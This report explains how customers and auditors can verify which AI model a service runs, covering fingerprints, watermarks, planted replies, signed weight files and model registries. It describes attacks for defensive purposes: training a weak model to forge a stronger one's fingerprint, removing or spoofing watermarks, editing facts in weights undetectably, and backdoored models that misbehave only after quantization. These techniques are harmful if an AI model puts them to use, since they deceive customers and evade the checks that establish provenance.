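Related models often share a fingerprint. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap's first guess at the parent of a retrained model was right in only 5 of 22 cases. Retraining can also make a model's fingerprint less like its parent's. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but Bruckner found that its one-word answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model.

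Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, presents Palmyra X5 as its own model. Bruckner could not distinguish it from Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and Parikh found that the two were each other's closest match. Palmyra X5 could be a wrapper around Qwen or a retrained version of it, but similar answers don't prove either.

Profiles also go out of date. When a developer updates the model behind an alias, as DeepSeek often does, an auditor with an old profile may wrongly accuse an honest reseller. Over periods of up to three months, the most common answer from 14 of Parikh's models stayed the same for 89% of questions, but neither study measured changes over longer periods. A profile can be wrong from the start, too. Parikh built the profiles from whichever hosts OpenRouter chose, and estimates that 17% of the answers in the Mistral Small 3.2 profile came from the endpoint that later failed to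 match it. All four mismatches remained when Parikh replaced the profiles with ones built from other hosts' answers.

A fingerprint can change during a conversation. Tian simulated a relay that sent the first four turns to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the rest to the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5. Later turns cost more because each request includes the whole conversation, so switching then can save more than half the bill. Haiku's replies took on Sonnet's style from the earlier turns, and a text classifier's detection rate fell from 87% to 54%. Random-number questions still exposed the substitutes, but in long conversations they also flagged the genuine Sonnet 28% of the time and a genuine Gemma model every time.

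Tian's remedy is to send the same conversation to the official endpoint several times and rank the suspect reply among the official ones. After four turns, the method caught 81% of substitutions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. The method took 16 extra requests, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

A dishonest provider can also train a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) introduces a version of this attack called GhostPrint. The table shows how often two tests accepted a small model as a larger model from the same family, before and after the imitation training. The last column compares the two models' scores on school mathematics problems.

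| Small model and its target | Accepted by LLMmap | Accepted by Model Equality Testing | Mathematics score, imitation and genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B as 7B | 12% before, 95% after | 7% before, 23% after | 9% and 50% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as 7B | 4% before, 76% after | 33% before, 40% after | 56% and 73% |
| Phi-3 mini as medium | 6% before, 80% after | 43% before, 60% after | 78% and 86% |

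Imitating a model from another family was much harder, and LLMmap accepted such imitations at most 6% of the time. The experiments used older models with no more than 14 billion weights, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on today's largest models. The attackers also knew what kind of questions the auditor would ask. When the CISPA researchers trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's tool choices, it passed AgentProv on the tasks it was trained on but failed on new ones.

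GhostPrint copied the larger models' style but not their ability. A mathematics test would easily expose the fake Gemma, but the fake Phi-3 scored only eight points below the genuine model, a gap that a short test could miss.

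## Watermarks and planted fingerprints

Besides relying on natural fingerprints, developers can plant an identifying mark and keep secret what a checker needs to find it. They can do this in three ways.

| Device | Who plants it | Who can check it | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark: a statistical signal in the wording of answers | Whoever runs the software that picks each token, usually the developer | Anyone with the secret key or access to a detector | Software using that key probably wrote at least part of the text |
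| Weight watermark: a signal built into the weights | The developer, before releasing the weights | Someone with the weights, or in some designs someone with the key and enough output | The weights probably descend from the marked ones |
| Planted reply: a secret question to which the model gives a set answer | The developer, or anyone else who can retrain the model | Anyone who knows the question and can reach the endpoint | The model that answered probably descends from the marked one |

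Researchers designed most of these marks to help owners prove copying or to help readers recognise AI-written text, not to help customers verify a service.

### How a text watermark works

The best-known scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, changes the step at which software turns a model's scores into a choice of token. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets out the procedure:

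1. Before each token, a pseudorandom function selects a fraction *g* of the vocabulary as the "green list". The selection depends on a secret key and on the preceding text, so it changes from token to token and looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The software adds a fixed bonus, *δ*, to the score of every green token and then draws a token as usual.
3. To check a text, a detector with the key works out the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are on it.

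A bonus of 2 multiplies a green token's odds by e², or about 7.4. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time with the bonus. But if the model gives 99.9% probability to a word that is not green, it still picks that word at least 99.3% of the time. The watermark therefore builds up where several wordings are plausible, and barely affects a date or the next digit of a sum. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains that a larger bonus makes the watermark easier to detect but produces worse text.

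In a text of *T* tokens without the watermark, about *gT* tokens will be green by chance. The detector measures how far the actual count exceeds this, in standard deviations:

*z* = (marked − *gT*) / √(*T* *g* (1 − *g*)).

*Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) uses the same formula and classifies a text as watermarked when *z* exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and that 130 of an answer's 200 tokens are marked. Chance alone would give about 100, so

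*z* = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2.

If *z* followed a normal distribution exactly, unmarked text would score this high about once in 90,000 times. An exact binomial calculation gives about once in 75,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the *z*-score is an approximation that flags more unmarked text than expected. It adds that even the binomial test is strictly valid only if the software classifies each token as green or not green independently of the others.

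Short answers give weak evidence. If 26 of 40 tokens are marked, the share is still 65%, but *z* is only 1.9, and unmarked text would score at least that high about 4% of the time. Editing also weakens the mark, because replacing a word can remove a marked token and also changes the green list for what follows. If each list depends only on the preceding token and someone replaces a random quarter of the 200 tokens, only 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of the positions keep both their token and their list. The expected number of marked tokens falls from 130 to about 117, and *z* falls to 2.4.

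### SynthID-Text and the schemes in use in 2026

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini models, picks tokens by a tournament instead of giving some of them a bonus. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes the method. A generator turns the secret key and the preceding text into a random seed, and a sampling step uses the seed to choose the next token. A scoring function later tests for the connection between the seeds and the chosen tokens.

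SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament. Suppose it draws eight candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities. A keyed function gives each candidate a 0 or a 1, and the software pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher value in each pair, breaking ties at random. Each later round uses a different keyed function, and after three rounds one token remains. When a first-round pair contains two different tokens, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, because it has a 0 only if both tokens did. Tokens in unmarked text have a 1 half the time, so a detector can average the values over a long passage and check whether the result is above one half. If all eight candidates are the same token, the tournament changes nothing, so SynthID-Text is also weak where the model has little choice.

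The key assigns its values without regard to meaning, so averaged over many keys, each token is chosen as often as it would be under the model's own probabilities. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google tested this on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between marked and unmarked answers. DeepMind released the code in October 2024, so other companies can run the scheme with their own keys.

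Text watermarks became much more common in 2026 because the EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text machine-identifiable. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic commits to marking text from every Claude model launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that the marking applies wherever Claude is offered. According to Simons' *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026), Anthropic based its scheme on SynthID-Text and applies it when Claude makes "low-stakes" choices between words.

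OpenAI announced its own scheme, textGrain, in October. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and its test results support this. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

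Few customers can check any of these marks. Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents it as a way to identify content made with Google's or its partners' tools. Press reports differ on whether it accepts text. *Google rolls out public AI detection tool as watermarking race heats up* (2026) lists text, while *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes a detector for images and videos. OpenAI limits its text detector to researchers and expert organisations that it approves case by case. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reports that in late November most people still could not test for Claude's mark. The relays in Wu and colleagues' study sold OpenAI and Anthropic models, so their customers could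 not have used this kind of test.

### Marks carried in the weights

A text watermark depends on the software that picks the tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls that software and can skip the watermarking step, so developers of such models have tried to build the watermark into the weights instead.

Some designs hide a pattern in the model's weights. Customers of a hosted service can't check for it because they don't have the weight file. Other designs train the model to write watermarked text even when the host uses ordinary software. These designs rely on an effect measured in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, where a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark. A developer can produce this effect deliberately by training the open-weight model to copy the outputs of a watermarked one. A customer with the key could then count green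 tokens as before.

Hosts and hobbyists routinely modify open-weight models, so the mark has to survive those changes. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) surveyed the most common modifications and tested marks against four kinds: quantization to 8 or 4 bits, pruning (setting some weights to zero), merging, and fine-tuning (further training on new data). It found that existing methods were not durable.

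Merging combines two models by mixing their weights, most simply by averaging them. If only one model carries the mark, averaging dilutes it. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a training method that resists this. When the researchers merged fine-tuned versions of a marked model, the result always carried a more detectable mark than fine-tuning alone had left, which was not true of the older method. The mark survived even better when one of the merged models was the original marked model. The improvement did not reduce the model's performance before merging.

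### Secret questions with set replies

Instead of marking every answer, a developer can train a model to give a set reply to a few secret questions. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe a scheme from Microsoft that uses a hash to choose the replies:

1. The owner writes ten unusual questions, either in ordinary language or as strings of random tokens, and a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
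2. For each question, software computes a hash of that question together with all ten questions and the whole list of replies. The last byte of the hash is a number from 0 to 255, which selects the reply.
3. The owner trains the model until it gives every selected reply with a probability of at least 90%. Ordinary questions in the training data keep the rest of its behaviour the same.
4. To test a suspect endpoint, the owner asks the ten questions. Two correct replies count as proof that the endpoint runs the owner's model or a descendant of it.

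Models without the training gave a selected reply less than once in 1,000 tries. There are 45 ways to choose two questions out of ten, so such a model would give the selected replies to two questions by chance with a probability of about 45 × 0.001², or one in 22,000.

The hash is meant to stop someone from putting odd questions to another company's model, writing down the replies, and presenting them as a fingerprint planted in advance. It does this by requiring the replies to follow from the questions. Russinovich and colleagues calculate that the chance of guessing all ten replies is at most (1/256)<sup>10</sup>. However, their test requires only two matches, and the person making the claim supplies both lists. A cheat could keep rearranging the lists until two of the model's natural replies fit, which would take about 1,500 attempts. Publishing a commitment to the questions before any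 dispute, or requiring many more matches, could prevent this.

The planted replies survived most of the changes the researchers tried. The table shows results for both kinds of question. "Strength" is the probability of the planted reply, and "rounds" is the number of passes through the questions the owner needs for a 99% chance of two correct replies.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 bits | Strength fell by less than 0.5% for most models and by less than 2.5% for all |
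| Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct on medical conversations | 1 to 25 rounds, depending on the system prompt |
| Fine-tuning the basic Llama 3 8B on instructions, then on medical conversations | 2 to 35 rounds |
| Rewording every question before it reached the model | Strength fell from 99% to 79% |
| Rewording every answer | 2 of 10 replies survived, just enough for a claim |

System prompts caused more trouble. An instruction to answer like a pirate defeated the test on every model when the training had not prepared it for system prompts. After training with many different system prompts, questions made of random tokens kept a strength above 99%, while questions in ordinary language averaged 82.8%. But a host can filter out random tokens more easily. *EverTracer* (2025) points out that harmless-looking queries in ordinary language each produce a different reply, so there is no single phrase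 to block.

Russinovich and colleagues did not test merging. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) rebuilt the scheme on three small Qwen and Llama models to compare it with others. It had to reconstruct the list of replies because the public release was incomplete. Before fingerprinting, none of the models gave a matching reply.

### Removal and forgery

The maker of a wrapper that presents Claude as its own model has a reason to remove Claude's mark, and rewording the answers is an obvious way to try. *Vaporizer* (2026) tested edits such as swapping, deleting and replacing words against several text watermarks, including SynthID-Text, and measured both the loss of detection and the damage to the text. But rewording every answer with a second model costs money, and Russinovich and colleagues remark, about planted replies, that someone with a good enough rewriting model might as well use it instead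 of the stolen one.

A seller that substitutes a cheap model for Claude would need to forge the watermark. *DITTO* (2025) trained one model on another's watermarked text, and a detector then attributed the imitator's output to the original. Many cheap models are already trained on the answers of expensive ones, so a substitute might acquire some of the watermark unintentionally. *RLSpoofer* (2026) imitated six watermarking schemes using only 100 pairs of example texts, with no access to the key or the detector.

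An attacker can also abuse a genuine watermark. If the mark survives small edits, changing a few words can reverse the text's meaning and leave the mark in place. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) reviews attempts to prevent this. Liu and Bu made the mark depend on the text's meaning, which makes it harder to forge, but their measure of meaning often missed changes caused by small edits. An and colleagues trained a replacement measure that is highly sensitive to edits that change the meaning but not to other edits.

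Companies have mostly responded by restricting access to their detectors. OpenAI says it keeps textGrain's detector off the public web because of the risk of errors. Restricting access also keeps forgers from using the detector to test their attempts, but it leaves customers dependent on the company that sells the model.

Cryptographers have proposed text watermarks that anyone can check. The developer signs the opening of an answer with a secret key, and the software encodes the signature in its choice of later words. Readers extract the signature and check it with a public key, which can't be used to make new signatures. The answer has to be long enough to hold a signature of several hundred bits, and changing one word of the signed passage makes the signature invalid. A valid signature would not tie the answer to a particular request, so a dishonest seller could reuse old signed text.

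### Using a mark to check a service

Owners want a mark that survives whatever a thief does to the model, while customers want to know that nobody has changed it. If a planted reply survives fine-tuning and 8-bit quantization, a customer who receives that reply cannot rule out either change, and a host that had tampered with the weights would probably still pass. A digital signature on the weight file is better suited to detecting changes.

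The rule of two replies in ten also suits owners better than customers, because an owner needs to show only that the endpoint uses the stolen model at all. Suppose the genuine model gives each planted reply 90% of the time, but a host sends it only a quarter of requests. Each question then gets its planted reply with probability 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5%, and the host passes with at least two of the ten 69% of the time. If it sends half its requests to the genuine model, it passes 98% of the time.

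Text watermarks have the same weakness when an auditor pools the answers. Take ten answers of 200 tokens each, five of them from the genuine model with 130 marked tokens apiece and five from an unmarked substitute with 100. The total is 1,150 marked tokens out of 2,000, which gives

*z* = (1,150 − 1,000) / √500 ≈ 6.7.

Several answers tested together can give stronger evidence of a watermark than one genuine answer, even if half of them came from another model. The auditor therefore has to test each answer separately, and each must be long enough for the test to work.

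Planted replies also require the questions to stay secret, because a host that learns a question can program the right reply into any model. Every check shows the host a question, although the host may not recognise it among ordinary requests. Under Chain & Hash, an owner who wants to convince a third party also has to hand over the full lists. Publishing the questions for all customers to use would make them worthless. Developers could plant thousands of questions and retire each after one use. A model with 5,000 questions would then allow 500 checks of ten questions each, which might be enough for a few trusted auditors but not for the public.

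A missing text watermark is also hard to interpret. The answer may be too short or too technical to carry a detectable one, the seller may have edited it, or the model may predate the scheme. OpenAI leaves the watermark off for API customers unless they turn it on. A relay that resells API access decides whether to turn it on, so the relay's customers cannot conclude anything from an unmarked answer.

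Claude's mark is more promising as a test of relays because Anthropic applies it by default. Suppose Anthropic opened its detector to the public and it worked as well as OpenAI's does on 400-token passages about psychology. If the detector missed 5% of watermarked passages, three long, unedited answers from a marked Claude model would all appear unmarked about once in 8,000 tests. A relay that failed this test would therefore be suspect. A pass would be less informative, because a company can use one key for all its models. OpenAI's detector, for example, reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. If Anthropic's worked the same way, a relay could sell the cheap Claude Haiku as Claude Opus and its answers would still carry a genuine mark.

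## Tampered weights and signed model files

A digital signature on a weight file can expose changes that leave a planted reply intact, but only if the developer signs the file and the host checks the signature and runs that exact file. Many people run a converted copy, which the developer's signature doesn't cover.

### How altered weights reach a host

Many developers publish their open-weight models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. A model's name there combines an account name and a title, as in "meta-llama/llama-3.3-70b-instruct", and anyone can open an account with a name similar to a developer's.

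Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated the danger of tampered weights in *PoisonGPT* (2023). They used a published editing method to change one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon but otherwise answered normally. They uploaded it to an account called "EleuterAI", without the "h". Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This suggests that the edit did little damage elsewhere, though a test of toxic language was unlikely to reveal a false claim about the moon. A tester would have to ask about the right fact among millions to catch such an edit.

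The model was downloaded more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, according to the AI Incident Database. Huynh thought most of the people who downloaded it knew about the edit. His company, Mithril Security, had a commercial interest in the problem because it was about to launch a tool for proving where models come from.

Criminals have since used the same trick. In May 2026 an account called "Open-OSS" copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The download count was almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the model had names that looked automatically generated. A host that judged the model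 by its popularity would have been misled. The harm came from a password-stealing script supplied with the model, not from altered weights.

An attacker can also take over a name that was once genuine. When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, someone else can register the account name and upload a different model under the old model name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) did this with abandoned names that still appeared in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues, and both cloud services deployed their files. Thousands of open-source projects also referred to models by names that anyone could claim.

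Some of these projects gave no sign of trouble. If a developer transfers a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the developer then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirection stops and the same line of code fetches the stranger's model. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose owners have disappeared. Users can protect themselves by requesting an exact revision of a model instead of whatever currently has its name.

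Attackers can also replace a model in storage. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a flaw in Google's Vertex AI software that could send a customer's uploaded model to storage controlled by an attacker. The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model before Google's service read it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google completed its fix in April 2026 and that the researchers saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. If the customer had signed the model before uploading it and Google had checked the signature when loading it, the replacement would have failed the check.

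Checking a model file before loading it does not protect against later changes in memory. Someone who controls the machine can overwrite some weights while the model is running, and the file on disk will still match its hash. A host can also load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing its original file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that a check has to cover both the original model and any adapter.

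Criminals did not alter a model's weights to change its answers in any of these cases. The altered weights came from researchers, and the criminals used ordinary malware. However, security companies know how to find the traces that malware leaves, whereas a model that is wrong about one subject may go unnoticed.

### Signing a model step by step

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for model signatures. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works with any type of model file and several kinds of key. The default in the accompanying software is Sigstore, an open-source signing system that ties each signature to a login instead of a permanent key. With Sigstore, signing works as follows:

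1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. This includes the weights, the settings, and the tokenizer, which converts text to tokens.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. The developer logs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new signing key to that login. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model, so there is no long-lived key for a thief to steal.
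4. The software signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, and the model's own files stay as they were.
5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log and returns a proof that the log contains them.
6. Before loading the model, the host's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and the proof. It also checks that the certificate names the developer the host expected.

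Suppose an attacker changes one weight in a model stored as 30 files. The hash of the file containing that weight no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker updates the manifest with the new hash, the signature no longer matches it. The attacker cannot sign the new manifest in the developer's name without access to the developer's login.

Hashing a 140-gigabyte model at one gigabyte a second takes over two minutes, which matters to a host that starts new machines whenever demand rises. *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating models as they load, focuses on hashing.

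### What the public log adds

A signature alone does not protect against a dishonest employee who is authorized to sign. Such an employee could sign an altered version of a model and send it to a single host. The signature would be valid, and nobody else would know that the altered version existed.

With a public log, the host's software rejects any signature without proof of a log entry, so the employee has to record the altered version where the developer can see it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives this as the reason for the log. Safe Chain could show pharmacies an invented history for its HIV medicines because Gilead did not see each record, whereas a public log lets a developer see every signature made in its name.

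The proof that an entry is in the log is short, even for a large log. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. With about a million entries (2<sup>20</sup>), this takes 20 rounds, and the proof consists of the 20 neighbouring hashes that a checker needs to recompute the final hash from the entry. Changing or removing an old entry would change the final hash, so anyone who had saved the original hash could detect the change.

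The log doesn't block the altered version, so the developer has to watch for unexpected entries and warn the hosts, some of which may already be running the model by then. Entries contain hashes, not weights, so an outsider who finds two versions cannot tell from the log how they differ. The log's operator could also show different entries to different people, unless independent observers compare the final hashes they receive.

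The OpenSSF format also allows signatures that never enter a log. A company can sign with its own permanent key or certificate, and a thief who copies that key can sign other versions in secret.

### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to check the models against NVIDIA's certificate, but includes no step for checking a public log. Its example is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that a customer has the copy NVIDIA published, but the customer must take NVIDIA's word that the copy came from Meta unaltered.

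Some developers sign their own models. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models on Hugging Face. IBM offers signatures for its Granite models and publishes the Sigstore identity users should expect, though it still calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF has built a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. Signing at upload is convenient, but it doesn't protect against changes made before the upload.

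There seem to be no public figures on how many hosts check a signature before loading a model. Sigstore's plan lets users either check signatures themselves or rely on the model hub. Relying on the hub is easier, but a fault there can affect everyone who downloads from it.

Signing has spread slowly in ordinary software, even though code signing has been possible for far longer than model signing. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined almost 5.9 billion commits, which are saved changes to source code, and found that 17.59% were signed. Only 0.02% of those signatures belonged to the category that includes Sigstore. Adoption may differ for AI models, because companies sign finished models for different reasons than programmers sign commits.

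### Linking a converted model to its original

A 4-bit version of a model has a completely different hash from the 16-bit original, and so does a copy in which somebody has changed one fact. The hashes show that both files differ from the original, but not whether the differences are harmless. Every converted version therefore needs its own signed record linking it to the model it was made from.

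Many converted models come from volunteers with no connection to the developer, and often they have no link to the original model, not even an unsigned one. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face name a base model, although some of the others may have been trained from scratch.

The person who converts a model could sign the result, but a dishonest converter can sign a tampered file too. A draft proposal by Sharif for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, defines a signed record that also ties the converted model to its parent and states how far the weights in each layer may differ.

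Small changes to a model's weights can still do harm. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, edited the weights for one word in a small Qwen model so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". No weight changed by more than a tenth of the standard deviation of the surrounding weights, and none of their three statistical checks detected the edit. The same approach worked on a second prompt but failed on a third.

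The alternative is to repeat the conversion and see whether the hashes match. This works only if two honest people who convert the same model get identical files, and often they don't. Liu and Tsai studied GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. GGUF software stores weights in small blocks, each with a scale, and searches for the scale that gives the least error. Some processors round after multiplying and again after adding, while others round only once at the end. If a machine keeps two digits, 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.12 comes to 1.4 + 0.12 = 1.5 with two roundings, and to 1.44 + 0.12 = 1.6 with one. When two scales are almost equally good, the difference can change which one the software picks.

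In one 4-bit model, these rounding differences changed 0.22% of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. If a checker doesn't know which machine and software produced a file, an attacker could hide among these differences about two million small, scattered edits to the model's 1.1 billion quantized weights.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no model file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion to GGUF with certainty. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data appeared to be available, but there was no full record of the software and machine used. By comparison, more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, come out identical when volunteers rebuild them.

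The score of 0 out of 198 is based on a strict standard, and many of these files may be reproducible with some guesswork. The researchers tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories of Qwen models. Using only the information on the models' pages, they could reproduce one. When they also specified the exact precision of each part of the model and a compiler setting that controls rounding, seven of the eight matched exactly on a standard PC processor. The precision of each part has to be specified because a file labelled "4-bit" may store some parts in more bits.

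Many conversions also use calibration data, which are measurements of which weights matter most, taken while the model processes sample text. When the researchers repeated these measurements with the same text, none of the 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly. Using the new values changed 141 of the 335 blocks of data in the converted model. Whoever converts the model therefore has to publish the original measurements and include their hash in the signed record.

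These gaps would be easy to close for new files. Turning off the combined rounding step made each of the four formats the researchers tested come out identical on two kinds of processor, with no measurable loss of quality. As of September 2026, the software's maintainers had not made this setting the default. Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a list of everything they used, and that independent volunteers repeat the work and post the results in a public log. Ordinary users could then read the results without converting anything themselves.

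Checking only part of each file would save work but would miss small edits. Suppose an attacker alters 10 of a model's blocks and a volunteer rebuilds a random 1% of them. The chance of catching at least one altered block is

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6%.

To raise it to 95%, the volunteer would have to rebuild about 26% of the file.

The study covers conversions done on CPUs. Commercial hosts commonly use formats produced on GPUs, which may be harder to reproduce exactly.

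### What a valid signature leaves open

An exact rebuild can't expose a fault that was already in the original model. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved, for example by writing insecure code, after conversion to GGUF. Nobody had tampered with the conversion, so a volunteer who repeated it would get the same harmful file and report a match.

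A signature also does not show whether a model was compromised during training. Google (2025) states that its approach to signing assumes nobody has compromised the systems that train the model. If an attacker has slipped harmful examples into the training data, the developer will sign the resulting weights in good faith. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, treats signed files as the first of three stages. The second would add signed links between models and the material they came from, and the third would add signed statements that software can check against a company's rules.

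A valid signature also doesn't prove the signer is the right one. The owner of "EleuterAI" could have signed the edited model with its own identity, and the check would have succeeded for anyone who expected that identity. Users need a trustworthy list of which signer belongs to which model.

Customers of a hosted model never receive the model file, and a valid signature on that file doesn't show that the host is running it. They need evidence from the machine that produced an answer, such as a hardware attestation, to connect that answer to the file's hash.

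## Registries, authorised sellers and the law behind a model name

A host could use a registry, a maintained list of genuine models, to look up whose signature to expect on each weight file, and a customer could use it to check which companies may sell the model. As of late 2026, no registry covers both for the whole market. Model hubs, developers, routers and governments each hold some of the information, usually because they needed it for something else.

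### What an entry would hold

A registry entry for Llama 3.3 70B, the model the tutoring app advertised, would need six kinds of information to be useful to hosts, customers and auditors.

| Field | What it would settle | Closest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and version | Which snapshot the name refers to, and who may sign it | Fixed identifiers in developers' interfaces |
| Hash of the weights, or a commitment for a closed model | Whether a file or proof belongs to that snapshot | File hashes on model hubs, for open weights only |
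| Permitted precisions | Whether a 4-bit copy is authorised | Precision labels on routers |
| Evaluation results | Which version the safety tests covered | Model pages and developers' safety reports |
| Authorised hosts and resellers | Whether a seller has permission | Cloud partners named in developers' documentation |
| Status | Whether the developer has withdrawn the version | Retirement notices |

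The fields in a registry entry depend on one another. For example, a safety score means little unless the entry also gives the hash and precision of the model that the evaluators tested.

For open-weight models, Hugging Face comes closest to a registry. A model's page shows the account that published it, the hashes of its large files and every earlier revision. Other people can propose evaluation results for the page. For example, *Add RedlineBench evaluation result* proposes adding a score of 49.3 on a contract-editing benchmark to the page for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The European Open Source AI Index records the developer, licence and weight files of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, but it is designed to compare models' openness. Neither site shows which hosts the developer has approved. A Hugging Face page is also only as trustworthy as the account that published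 it, as the fake "EleuterAI" account showed.

### Version names and the model field

For closed models, the nearest thing to a registry entry is the identifier in the developer's interface. These identifiers can mislead because a fixed version and a moving alias may look alike. According to Anthropic, "claude-sonnet-4-6" always refers to one snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the newest dated version of Sonnet 4.5. In a 2025 version of *Choosing a model*, Anthropic also promised that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every cloud platform, which gives customers of those platforms a claim they could test.

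Google and OpenAI also offer both kinds of name. Google advises most businesses to use a "stable" Gemini name. Google moves a "latest" name to a different model with each new release and gives two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company moved its "chat-latest" alias three times between June and October 2026.

A model's answers may change even if its name doesn't. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, it corrected a fault in how it encoded images, which had made both models worse at understanding images. The names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. A registry that recorded only the weights could have missed this change, so an entry would also need a version number for the software around the model.

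OpenAI's list of models already works a little like a status field. It gives a shutdown date of 1 April 2027 for the November 2025 snapshot of GPT-5.1. A retirement date only shows when a model will become unavailable, whereas a recall would have to include an instruction to stop using a version now and the reason for it.

The reply includes a model field that names the model that answered. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how this worked for Fable 5 in June 2026. If a safety classifier blocked a request before Fable produced any output, and the app's developer had asked for an automatic retry, the field named Opus 4.8. If the reply was streamed word by word and the classifier blocked it partway through, the start of the reply had already named Fable, so software had to detect the change from a marker at the point of the switch or from the usage record at the end. A program that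 logged only the first name would have recorded the wrong model.

Once a conversation had switched, later requests could go straight to Opus for about an hour. The replies to those requests named Opus in the model field but had no marker of a switch. Inspect, testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), records which model served each answer. A dishonest relay can write any name in the model field, so none of this helps its customers.

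### What governments require

China has the largest official list. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that rules from 2022 and 2023 required some companies to file their recommendation and media-generating algorithms with the authorities. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must now also file their service if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 services filed between April 2024 and the end of 2025, 446 of them in 2025.

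Sabio writes in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* that an app that calls someone else's filed model usually needs only a simpler local registration. Local regulators had registered 435 such apps and functions by the end of 2025. China's internet regulator tells the operators of these apps to display the name and filing number of the model they use, either prominently or on the product's details page.

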